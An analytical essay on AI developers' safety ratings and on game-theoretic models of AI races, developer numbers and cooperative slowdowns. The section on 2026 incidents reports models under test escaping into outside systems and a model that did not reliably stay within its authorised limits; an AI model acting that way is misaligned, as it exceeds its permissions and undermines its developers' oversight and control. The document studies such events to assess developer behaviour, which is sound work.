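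Publishing a safety policy is easier than implementing it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked companies how fully they had implemented theirs. Google DeepMind said its framework was fully implemented, Anthropic and Meta said theirs were substantially implemented, and OpenAI said the work was in progress. But FLI's reviewers graded OpenAI's framework above Google DeepMind's. A company can finish implementing an undemanding policy sooner, so measuring developers by the share of commitments they keep may overrate those that commit to little.

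### The incidents and pauses of 2026

FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so later events can test its grades. In 2026 FLI's four highest-rated companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) each disclosed that models under test had entered outside systems.

This doesn't show that the ratings are backwards. The same four companies had the highest scores on the autumn edition of the Intelligence Index, and a more capable model is more likely to find a way out of a test environment. A company also has to notice an incident and admit to it before anyone else can count it. Suppose a careful company has a 20% chance of an incident in a given year and a 90% chance of disclosing one that happens. Outsiders then have an 18% chance of learning of an incident. If a careless company has a 60% chance of an incident and a 20% chance of disclosing it, outsiders have only a 12% chance of learning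 of one, so the careless company would look safer.

The incidents reveal a weakness in the Safety Index. OpenAI came first in risk assessment, largely because it tested its models so broadly. But testing a model for dangerous abilities is itself dangerous if the model can escape, and the indicator closest to this risk covers only the controls on a company's internal use of its models. The reviewers had noticed the related problem that OpenAI finished its external safety tests only after its staff were already using the model widely.

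The companies' next actions are better evidence of their priorities. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After another incident on 20 September, it announced a broader pause covering training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

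Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

All of these decisions involved a sacrifice, but a careless company might have made some of them too. After a widely reported break-in, customers, investors and regulators expect a response, so the reputational benefit b is large. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of care, because OpenAI acted on its own test results before any customer had the model. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and the delay was fairly short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

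Anthropic's pauses seem to have set it back less than OpenAI's did. It released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after announcing them, and halting an evaluation doesn't directly delay a product. On this evidence, OpenAI, second in FLI's ranking, gave up more in 2026 than Anthropic, which came first. But OpenAI was also responding to the more prominent incident, and neither company has published how much its pauses set it back.

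These events don't show whether highly rated developers behave better or only disclose more. If DeepSeek or xAI had paused a training run, neither would have had to announce it. FLI's domain grades give a partial answer, because some domains depend more than others on a company's own disclosures. Much of the current-harms domain consists of safety benchmarks that outsiders can run, while the risk-assessment domain depends almost entirely on what the company reveals about its testing.

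With grades converted to numbers, the top three companies average 2.3 in risk assessment, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both get zero. In current harms, the top three average 2.2 and the two Chinese companies get 1.7 each, so the gap shrinks from 2.3 points to about 0.5. This suggests that much of the gap between these companies comes from disclosure, although the comparison is rough because lawsuits and military work also lowered the leaders' grades in current harms.

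The low ratings of xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral reflect more than a lack of disclosure. The three companies average 0.2 in current harms, two points below the leaders. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of minors on a large scale. The reports emerged without any disclosure by xAI.

### How far the safety share moves

To turn ratings into a safety share, an analyst has to choose a cut-off, and nothing in the ratings says where it should be. Six developers have both a 2026 grade from FLI and a score on v5 of the Intelligence Index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Their v5 scores add up to 302. If a grade of C is enough to count as safety-focused, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google qualify. By number,

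S = 3/6 = 50%

Weighted by capability,

S = (65 + 62 + 61)/302 = 62%

Changing the cut-off matters far more than changing the weights.

| Lowest grade that counts | Developers that qualify | S by number | S by capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (1.0) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta | 67% | 79% |
| C (2.0) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 50% | 62% |
| C+ (2.3) | Anthropic | 17% | 22% |
| B- (2.7) | none | 0% | 0% |

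OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below a C+. FLI gives OpenAI a C in its summary table but a C+ in the results text of the same publication. Using the higher grade would double S by number, from 17% to 33%, and raise S by capability from 22% to 42%.

S also depends on which developers are included. With a cut-off of C, it is 33% by number among all nine companies that FLI rates, but 100% among the three developers within five points of the top v5 score. Defining the frontier narrowly therefore lowers N and raises S, and both changes look like good news. Moonshot AI, which came fifth among the developers with v5 scores, has no FLI grade. If it were added to the six and counted as careless, S at a cut-off of C would fall from 50% to 43% by number and from 62% to 54% by capability.

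Changes in S over time are just as fragile. In the summer of 2025, only Anthropic and OpenAI among these six had a C or better, so S was 33%. A year later it was 50%, entirely because Google DeepMind's score had risen from 1.76 to 2.01, which is 0.01 above the cut-off. If all seven reviewers graded every domain, one reviewer lowering one grade by one step, say from C to C-, would reduce the overall score by about 0.007. Two or three such changes would return S to 33%.

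More fundamentally, the grades measure how good a company's practices look, while S is supposed to count companies that choose to make sacrifices for safety. Reviewers attributed the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to Chinese regulation, and following the law is not the same as choosing to make a sacrifice. FLI considers even its top scorers far from adequate. A claim that S has risen means little without the list of developers, the cut-off and the kind of evidence behind it.

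### Developers controlled by one person

Some observers think that developers controlled by one person tend to get worse safety ratings. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, Musk controls xAI, and Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek. In FLI's latest ratings, these three companies average 0.81, compared with 2.32 for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where control is supposedly more spread out. One proposed explanation is that people who end up in sole control of an AI company may be unusually willing to take risks or unusually optimistic about safety.

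The pattern weakens when more companies are included. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, the three individually controlled companies, rank lowest of the six. Three companies picked at random from the six would be the bottom three one time in twenty. FLI also rates Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which people don't usually describe as one person's company, and all three scored below Meta. Including them lowers the other group's average to 1.5, and three companies picked at random from all nine would rank at least as badly as Meta, xAI and DeepSeek about 19% of the time.

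The classification is also debatable because Google DeepMind belongs to a company that two people control. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes at Google's parent company. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all had founders who worried about the dangers of advanced AI, and those founders may have shaped both the ownership structure and the safety practices, which would also explain any link between the two.

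A more modest claim is that individual control makes a company's behaviour more variable, because nobody can overrule the owner. Changes in the ratings loosely fit this claim. Between the summers of 2025 and 2026, the individually controlled companies Meta and xAI gained 0.26 points and lost 0.58 respectively, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai each gained between 0.02 and 0.26. However, the greater variation comes almost entirely from xAI, which also, for the first time since the Index began, did not return FLI's survey.

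People disagree about whether it is bad for developers to vary widely in how careful they are. A reckless developer can push the frontier forward alone, and a cautious one can't stop it, so a mix of very careful and very careless companies may be more dangerous than a group of average ones. The counterargument is that if average behaviour leads to disaster anyway, unusual companies offer the only chance of avoiding it. If the first argument is right, the score of the worst frontier developer, which is 0.33 on FLI's list of nine, matters as well as the safety share.

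## What models of an AI race say about the number and mix of developers

Researchers have used formal models to study how the number and mix of developers affect risk. They specify what each developer wants and what it can choose, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only its own choice.

Five models published between 2013 and 2026 give different results on whether having fewer developers is safer. In three of them, fewer is mostly safer. In the fourth, more is safer once there are at least two, and in the fifth, competition can make firms release AI either too early or too late. The results differ because of a few assumptions, mainly about whose carelessness can cause a catastrophe and what a new developer adds to the race.

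### What teams know about their rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models N teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The outcome depends only on the winner's AI, which works safely with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is small, a less capable team can win by skipping precautions, but when μ is large, capability usually decides the race.

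Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/N chance of winning. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s on average and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the extra chance is worth εse/μ. But the team would have won 1/N of the time anyway, and in those cases it now has an extra chance ε of causing a disaster, which costs it ε/N. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

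se/μ = 1/N

This gives s = μ/(eN), so the risk of disaster is

1 − μ/(eN)

as long as μ is below eN. Above that, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

More teams make the race more dangerous because each one is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe. When enmity (e) and μ are both 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. The number of teams (N) affects the risk only through the product eN, so halving either N or e reduces the risk by the same amount.

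The effect of N can reverse if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team expects to win and takes precautions, while a weak team gambles. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/k, where k = eN − e + 1, or complete safety if x is above k. The overall risk is

1 − Nμ/((N + 1)k) if μ < k

(k/μ)^N / (N + 1) if μ ≥ k

With an enmity of 0.5, k is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five. Going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% at μ = 1, but lowers it from 2.1% to 0.5% at μ = 6.

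This is because a disaster now requires every team's capability to be below k. At μ = 6, the chance that two teams both fall below k (1.5) is 1 in 16, while the chance that five teams all fall below k (3) is 1 in 32. When that happens, the best of the five also tends to be closer to k and takes more precautions, so it causes a disaster one time in six, compared with one time in three for the better of two teams.

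If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and it takes only as much risk as it needs to stay ahead of the runner-up. With more teams, the runner-up tends to be closer in capability, so the risk rises with N at any μ. The table shows the risks these formulas give at an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
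|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 19% |

Real developers learn a good deal about each other from public test scores, and the more they know, the weaker the case for adding teams. Even when teams know only their own capability, adding teams reduces the risk in this example only if the risk is already low. At a μ of about 3.8, the risk is 5% with either two teams or five. At lower values of μ, the risk is higher with five teams than with two.

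Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge would usually help and that dividing them would help only in very specific situations. Their model can't test the safety share, S, because every team in it cares equally about avoiding a disaster.

### The most reckless developer

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, lets players differ in how much risk they would accept in order to win. Each player i chooses xᵢ, which measures how loosely it restricts its technology. A looser technology is stronger, but if anyone's x passes an unknown threshold, a catastrophe strikes everyone. Otherwise, player i wins the contest with probability

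xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α)

where α measures how strongly the contest favours the strongest technology.

Surviving but losing is worth 0, a catastrophe is worth −1, and winning is worth π. A player with π = 0 would accept no extra danger to win. Polborn finds this attitude in the memoir of Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. When Compton first heard that a bomb might ignite the oceans, he thought it better to be enslaved by the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. He went ahead after calculations put the risk at slightly under three in a million.

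A player whose restrictions are tighter than a rival's reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, because the loosest technology determines the risk. It therefore loosens them to match the rival's. In equilibrium every player has the same value of x, and the player with the highest π determines that value.

A higher safety share may therefore not reduce risk at all. In Polborn's worked example, risk rises in proportion to x. With α = 3 and five developers whose π is 0.5, the chance of catastrophe is 18%. It is still 18% if four of them become much more cautious and their π falls to 0.05. It falls to 2.3% only if the fifth changes too. When the first four change, S rises from 0% to 80% if it measures what developers care about, but doesn't rise if it measures their conduct, because the cautious developers copy the reckless one.

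The most reckless player weighs a better chance of winning against a lower chance of survival. Polborn defines the survival elasticity as the percentage by which everyone's chance of survival falls when restrictions become 1% looser. In the safest equilibrium, the player stops loosening when this elasticity equals

απ(N − 1) / (N(N + π))

This expression measures the incentive to be reckless. With a single developer, N − 1 is zero, so the developer has no such incentive and takes no risk. Adding a second developer creates the danger, and whether a third makes it worse depends on π, as the table shows for α = 1.

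| Value of winning, π | Pull with two players | Pull with three | Pull with four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 0.417 | 0.513 | 0.536 |

Adding a third player to a two-player race lowers the pull only if π is below 1. Adding a fourth lowers it if π is below 5, and adding a fifth lowers it if π is below 11. Enough extra players would therefore reduce the pull for any π.

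An extra player makes it less likely that a little more strength will decide the contest, which reduces the temptation to loosen restrictions. But it also reduces each player's chance of winning, so each has a smaller expected prize to lose in a catastrophe. If π is small, the prize hardly matters, and players mainly fear the catastrophe itself, which is just as bad for them however many rivals they have.

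Polborn considers a π below 1 a mild assumption, because at π = 1 a player would be indifferent between certain defeat and an even chance of victory or catastrophe, and he expects almost everyone to refuse such a bet. But π rises with fear of the rival. It equals e/(1 − e), where e is enmity in the notation of Armstrong and colleagues, so an enmity of 0.5 corresponds to a π of 1 and 0.91 to about 10. A developer that sees a rival's victory as nearly as bad as extinction could be in the range where a third competitor adds danger.

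The two models differ mainly in whether a losing team can cause harm. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a losing team's carelessness harms nobody, so a team that will probably lose has little reason to be careful. In Polborn's model, a losing team can still destroy the world, itself included, so even a team with a small chance of winning has reason to be careful. Which model is more realistic depends on whether one AI system will quickly make all the others irrelevant.

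Polborn's conclusion about N also assumes that a newcomer is no more reckless than the most reckless existing player. In his example with α = 3, the risk is 6.7% when there are two players with a π of 0.1. A third player with the same π lowers the risk to 6.1%, but one with a π of 0.2 raises it to 11%. How reckless an entrant is can therefore matter much more than the change in N. A larger field is also more likely to include someone very reckless.

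These figures describe the best equilibrium. Everyone choosing the loosest possible restrictions is always an equilibrium, because a player who is careful when all the others are reckless only reduces its own chance of winning.

### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a much less favourable conclusion about extra competitors than Polborn's earlier model. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of intellectual tasks, but leaves less for safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

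This fits cases where a regulator breaks up a company, or where researchers leave to found a rival and draw investment away from their old employer. It fits less well when a newcomer brings money that would otherwise have gone to another industry.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which the race is so dangerous that AGI's expected value for a firm that builds it turns from positive to negative, yet firms keep racing. Dziuda explains in an article from her school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

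Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 60 to the winner and that every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe. A firm sure of winning would then gain from building AGI only if the chance of catastrophe were below 37.5%. Now suppose that so many firms have joined the race that the chance is 50%. The winner can expect 30 − 50 = −20, so no firm would build AGI at that risk if it were the only developer. But a firm that stays out while others race can expect −50. If it enters with a one-in-three chance of winning, and its entry hardly changes the danger, it can expect 10 − 50 = −40. It therefore enters, although every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI.

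Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Extra resources can make AGI safer when the market is below the critical size, because firms can then spend more on safety, but they make it more dangerous when the market is above that size. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a small market. Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

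The mix of developers can matter as well as the number, so risk can fall even when another developer joins the race. UChicago Harris reports that a government-sponsored project that put safety before speed could improve the overall outcome, partly because private firms would respond by becoming more cautious.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a bleaker two-player race, in which the size of the possible catastrophe does not affect when the players deploy AGI. Both bear the risk whoever deploys first, so it cancels out when they compare deploying now with waiting. In Polborn's model, the danger does affect the players' choices, because the most reckless player can increase it by going further.

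### Releasing AI too early or too late

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when firms release a system they have already developed. The model has two firms and two periods, and each firm's system is unsafe with probability λ. In the first period, a firm can release its system or test it privately. Releasing it reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can then withdraw it if it isn't. A private test detects an unsafe system with probability β.

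A firm with the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe system and pays L for the harm done by an unsafe one. If both firms release at the same time, they share the market equally. If one releases a safe system first, it keeps more than half of the market, a share k, after its rival arrives.

Choi and colleagues compare competing firms with firms that coordinate to maximise their joint profit. Suppose that private tests are perfect. An early release then teaches the firms nothing extra, and its immediate expected payoff is

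E_s = (1 − λ) − λL

If E_s is negative, coordinating firms wait. But a competing firm also gains from getting ahead of its rival. This gain is

E_p = δ × P × (k − 1/2)

where δ is the weight that firms give to the second period and P is the chance that both systems are safe. If E_p is larger than the expected loss, both firms release early whatever the other does. If E_p is between half the loss and the whole loss, each releases early only if it expects the other to do so. Joining a rival is cheaper than going alone because the two firms split the market and its losses.

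For example, suppose λ is 20%, L is 4.5, δ is 1 and the systems' flaws are independent. The expected loss from early release is 0.1, and both systems are safe 64% of the time. If the first mover keeps 80% of the market, the gain is 0.19 and both firms rush. If it keeps 60%, the gain is 0.064 and a firm rushes only if it expects its rival to rush. If it keeps 55%, the gain is 0.032 and both firms wait.

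Firms have more reason to rush when their systems are similar. If one system is safe, a similar one is more likely to be safe too, so a firm is more likely to face a rival in the second period and gains more from a head start. In the example, if the first mover keeps 65% of the market, the gain from a head start is 0.096 when the systems' flaws are independent, which is just below the loss, and 0.12 when the flaws are identical.

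Imperfect tests can lead to delay instead. Suppose the systems have identical flaws, so that one firm's release shows both firms whether their systems are safe. Suppose also that λ is 25%, L and δ are unchanged, the first mover keeps 60% of the market and tests detect 75% of unsafe systems. Each firm earns 0.19 if both release early and 0.13 if both wait, so both would be better off releasing early. But if only one releases early, it earns 0.075, while the other learns from the result and earns 0.30, so neither is willing to go first.

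Such a delay costs the firms money but may benefit everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that when the potential harm to society is large, it is usually best for neither firm to release early. They compare coordination and competition between two firms, so their model doesn't show how a fourth or fifth developer would affect the outcome. It also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period, which is more realistic for a faulty medical chatbot than for an AI that has escaped human control.

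### Racing to superhuman AI

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab spends 5% of its compute on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. If labs go slower, they know more about safety by the time they reach each level of capability, but they also spend longer with dangerous systems. In Gan's main scenario, the extra knowledge matters more, so going slower reduces risk.

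A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stands to gain. If no catastrophe happens, the labs compete for a prize, and a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win it. A lab with a one-year lead over two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level.

The cost of delay to a lab determines how fast it goes. Gan adds up the monthly risk over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard. In equilibrium, a lab accepts one more month of delay only if this cuts the cumulative hazard by at least

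Nr + κ(N − 1)f

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and f is the prize's share of the industry's total value. (Gan writes f as π, which has a different meaning in Polborn's model.) The N in Nr appears because each lab counts only 1/N of the danger that its speed creates. The other term appears because a faster lab takes part of the prize from N − 1 rivals.

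A common rule that gives every lab the same research share has a threshold of only r. It takes all the danger into account, and it doesn't affect who wins because it slows all labs equally. With three labs, r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and f = 0.5, the threshold for racing labs is 8.3% a month, 33 times the threshold for a common rule.

| Number of labs | Threshold for a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
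|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% in the table is an assumed input. Gan takes it and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chooses κ so that three labs use half their compute for capability research. The model calculates how risk would change from that starting point with fewer labs, more labs or a common rule.

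Gan also reports a case with a starting risk of 25%. The common rule lowers this to 3.8%, so racing adds 21 percentage points instead of 69. The threshold for a month's delay falls from 8.3% to 1.7%. If the starting risk is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes three labs choose to spend half their compute on research. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are lower, at 5 to 10%, but those surveys did not ask about a full-speed race, which should be more dangerous.

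Gan's comparison of two, three and four labs also depends on dividing the industry's hazard by the number of labs, so that at any given speed four labs together are no more dangerous than two. This isolates the effect of competition, but a real newcomer would bring its own chance of an accident. In a variant where each lab carries a fixed hazard, the threshold is 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three, additional labs can therefore lead each lab to go slower. Gan finds that total risk still rises with each lab added, from one to five, because there are more labs that could cause a catastrophe.

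The reward for being first can matter more than the number of labs. If speed didn't affect who won, the risk of catastrophe with three labs would be 12%, compared with 53% for two labs in the ordinary race. Halving the value of a head start would reduce the risk with three labs to 49%, slightly lower than if one lab were removed.

In Gan's model, a version of open source would also remove the race. If every lab immediately published its capability findings, nobody could get ahead, and labs would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about shared information, because the teams in their model learn how capable their rivals are, whereas Gan's labs receive their rivals' discoveries. In practice, labs publish late, keep some research private and can't prevent foreign competitors from using what they publish.

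Gan's results also show that the benefit of safety spending depends on whether labs do it under a common rule. If every lab spent 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would offset part of the benefit by raising their capability research from 50% to 75% of compute. With the same safety spending under a common rule, the risk would be 4%.

### Restraint by one developer

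Models differ on whether a safety-focused developer reduces risk by slowing down when its rivals don't. In Polborn's model, one player's restraint has no direct effect on safety as long as another player keeps looser restrictions. In Gan's model, each lab adds its own hazard, so one lab's restraint reduces the risk.

When one of the three labs in Gan's model cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, the level that the common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%. The common rule would reduce it to 6%, so one lab's restraint achieves 27% of the rule's reduction in risk. The proportion is similar for milder cuts. One lab cutting research to 5% achieves 28% of the reduction from a common 5% rule, and one cutting to 10% achieves 30% of the reduction from a common 10% rule.

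Most of the reduction in risk comes from the restrained lab itself. If its rivals had continued at full speed, the risk would have been about 61%, so their response accounts for only about 4 of the 18 percentage points.

Rivals may also respond to one lab's restraint by going faster, and this is more likely when there are more labs. When one lab slows slightly in a race between N equal labs, the others slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps without it, and speed up if it is worth less. With two labs this threshold is zero, so the other lab always slows down. With three labs it is 3, the ratio Gan assumes, so a slight slowdown has almost no effect on rivals. With four labs it is 8, so at Gan's ratio the rivals would speed up if they had room to.

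Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about unilateral restraint. According to UChicago Harris, if a firm can convince its competitors that it will move slowly and invest more in safety, they should slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off. But the promise has to be credible, because competitors would have little reason to slow down if the firm could quietly speed up again.

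### Which assumptions decide the answer

| Model | Effect of more developers | Assumption that drives the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | More risk, unless teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking | Only the winner's precautions matter |
| Polborn | More risk when a second arrives, then less if π is below 1 | The loosest restrictions determine the risk for everyone |
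| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More risk | Developers divide a fixed pool of resources |
| Choi and colleagues | Release can be too early or too late when two firms compete | A first mover gains market share, but a rival can learn from its release |
| Gan | More risk | Speed wins a prize, and each lab counts only part of the danger it creates |

All five models leave out the danger that a few developers could gain too much power.

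The models share the assumption that developers benefit from getting ahead. Epoch AI found that the median leader in test scores stayed in front for only about seven weeks, which suggests that such a lead has brought little benefit so far. In Gan's main scenario, a seven-week lead improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 13%. But developers may expect the final lead to be far more valuable than earlier ones, especially if AI starts to speed up its own development. In that case, the short leads so far are a poor guide to how hard developers will race.

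*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. Participants in pairs repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate rewards, but also built up a risk to the participant who made them. This risk could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

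Participants chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind, and less often when they were ahead. Their opponent's choices and their own position in the race affected their behaviour more than their attitudes to risk did. These findings come from exploratory analyses and need confirmation, but they support the assumption that developers respond to what their rivals do. They also suggest that a close follower may be more dangerous than a leader. This can't be fully examined with any of the five models, because none of them tracks changes in who leads over a long race.

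Every race in the experiment had two participants, so it doesn't test the effect of N. One participant's carelessness also didn't endanger the other, whereas shared danger is central to the models by Polborn and Gan. Testing the disagreement between those models would require groups of different sizes in which one participant's unsafe choices could make everyone lose.

Evidence from real companies is less direct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies risk losing market share to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for more testing. It also found little evidence about how well companies' voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

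## Whether fewer developers can agree to slow down

A small group of developers should find it easier to agree to slow down together. Two developers have only one relationship to monitor, while five have ten and ten have 45. Each member of a small group also gets a larger share of the agreement's benefits, and so loses more if it collapses. Such an agreement would be valuable because, by Gan's estimate, one lab's restraint reduces risk by only 27% as much as a common rule would.

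### How patient the developers must be

An agreement is self-enforcing if every member does better by keeping it than by breaking it, even without a court or regulator to punish cheats. The textbook condition for this comes from the economics of cartels. Suppose N equal firms agree to go slowly and together earn a profit of 1 per period, so each earns 1/N. A firm that breaks the agreement takes the whole market for one period. After that, its rivals race too, and competition reduces every firm's profit to zero.

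Let δ, the firm's patience, be the weight it gives to next period's profit compared with this period's. Keeping the agreement is worth

(1/N)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1/(N(1 − δ))

and breaking it is worth 1. Firms therefore keep the agreement if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

Two firms need a patience of at least 0.5, and five need 0.8.

A period lasts as long as rivals take to notice a breach. If a firm discounts profits by 10% a year and its rivals take a year to notice, its patience is 0.91, which is enough for an agreement among eleven firms. If they take three years, its patience is 0.75, which is enough for only four. Cartel members can often learn of a price cut from their customers, but a developer can train a model and use it internally for months before anyone outside knows it exists.

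The textbook model also assumes that rivals can punish a breach afterwards. With AI, one breach might be final, for example if it gave a developer a lead that nobody could ever close. Suppose a firm that breaks the agreement has a chance q of keeping the whole market forever. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (1 − 1/N)/(1 − q)

Since δ is always below 1, no agreement can last if q is 1/N or more. A 20% chance of a final victory therefore rules out an agreement among five firms, while two firms could sustain one at any chance below 50%.

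| Number of firms | Patience needed | Patience needed if a breach has a 15% chance of being final |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.90 | No amount is enough |

Real developers differ in size, and smaller ones are harder to keep in an agreement because they give up less by cheating. A developer with a market share of s needs a patience of at least 1 − s to stay in. The effective number of developers is therefore a poor guide to whether an agreement will hold. If five developers have shares of 40%, 40%, 10%, 5% and 5%, the effective number is only 3.0, but the two smallest need a patience of at least 0.95.

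### Independent decisions

Without an agreement, each developer decides for itself what to release. If each has an independent chance p of a reckless release, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is 5%, this is 14% for three developers and 40% for ten.

Well-meaning developers face a similar problem, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, the one who most overestimates its benefits is likely to go ahead. Suppose releasing a model would do 1 unit of harm overall, and each developer's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A single developer would wrongly judge the release beneficial 16% of the time, but at least one of five developers would do so 58% of the time.

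Adding developers makes a mistake more likely when each can act alone, but less likely when they have to decide together. If they release the model only when a majority favours it, the chance of a mistake is 7% with three developers and 3% with five, because their errors tend to cancel out.

In another argument, AI development is like drawing balls from an urn. Some balls are safe AI systems and some are unsafe, and each extra project is another draw. People who make this argument usually add that attack is easier than defence, so one unsafe system could do more harm than several safe ones could prevent. They want fewer projects, and careful inspection of each system before anyone builds the next. Critics reply that a single developer could also protect everyone, by finding a reliable way to control AI and sharing it, or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training methods are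 dangerous. But developers have commercial reasons to keep valuable discoveries to themselves.

Developers' results are also correlated, because they use similar methods, hire each other's staff and read the same research. Suppose that half the time either all developers make a reckless release or none do, and the rest of the time their results are independent. With a 5% risk each, the chance of at least one reckless release among ten developers falls from 40% to 23%. If their results were always the same, the chance would be 5% for any number of developers. However, correlation doesn't change the average number of reckless releases, so they are more likely to happen together, and when every developer is reckless, no careful one is left to help.

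The test escapes at four developers in 2026 are some evidence of correlation. The urn argument also depends on the number of dangerous models rather than companies, so one company that trains ten such models draws from the urn ten times.

### When two firms would pause

The cartel model leaves out the possibility that a catastrophe could also harm the reckless developer that causes it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies whether this shared danger could lead two profit-seeking firms to slow down without government intervention. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. If the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

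Fudenberg and Koh model a firm whose profits grow at rate α for each unit of its own progress and shrink at a smaller rate, β, for each unit of its rival's. They summarise the danger of racing as a single number, the effective hazard, and compare it with the extra growth that racing brings.

| Effective hazard | Which patterns of behaviour are stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
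| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

The lower limit is the extra growth in each firm's profits when both race instead of keeping pace with safety. The upper limit is the extra growth a firm gets by racing when its rival races regardless. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example with an effective hazard of 0.9, two equally advanced firms that start at the edge of safety would each earn 16% more by pacing together than by racing. But if one firm has a small lead and its rival is certain to keep racing, the leader loses about 1.5% by slowing until the rival catches up. The leader therefore races too, although both firms would prefer to pace together.

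Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI developers as being in a prisoner's dilemma. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so only outside enforcement helps. By contrast, in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm wants to slow down if it believes its rival will too, so credible information about the rival may be enough. But if both firms think the danger is small, they will race even if they trust each other.

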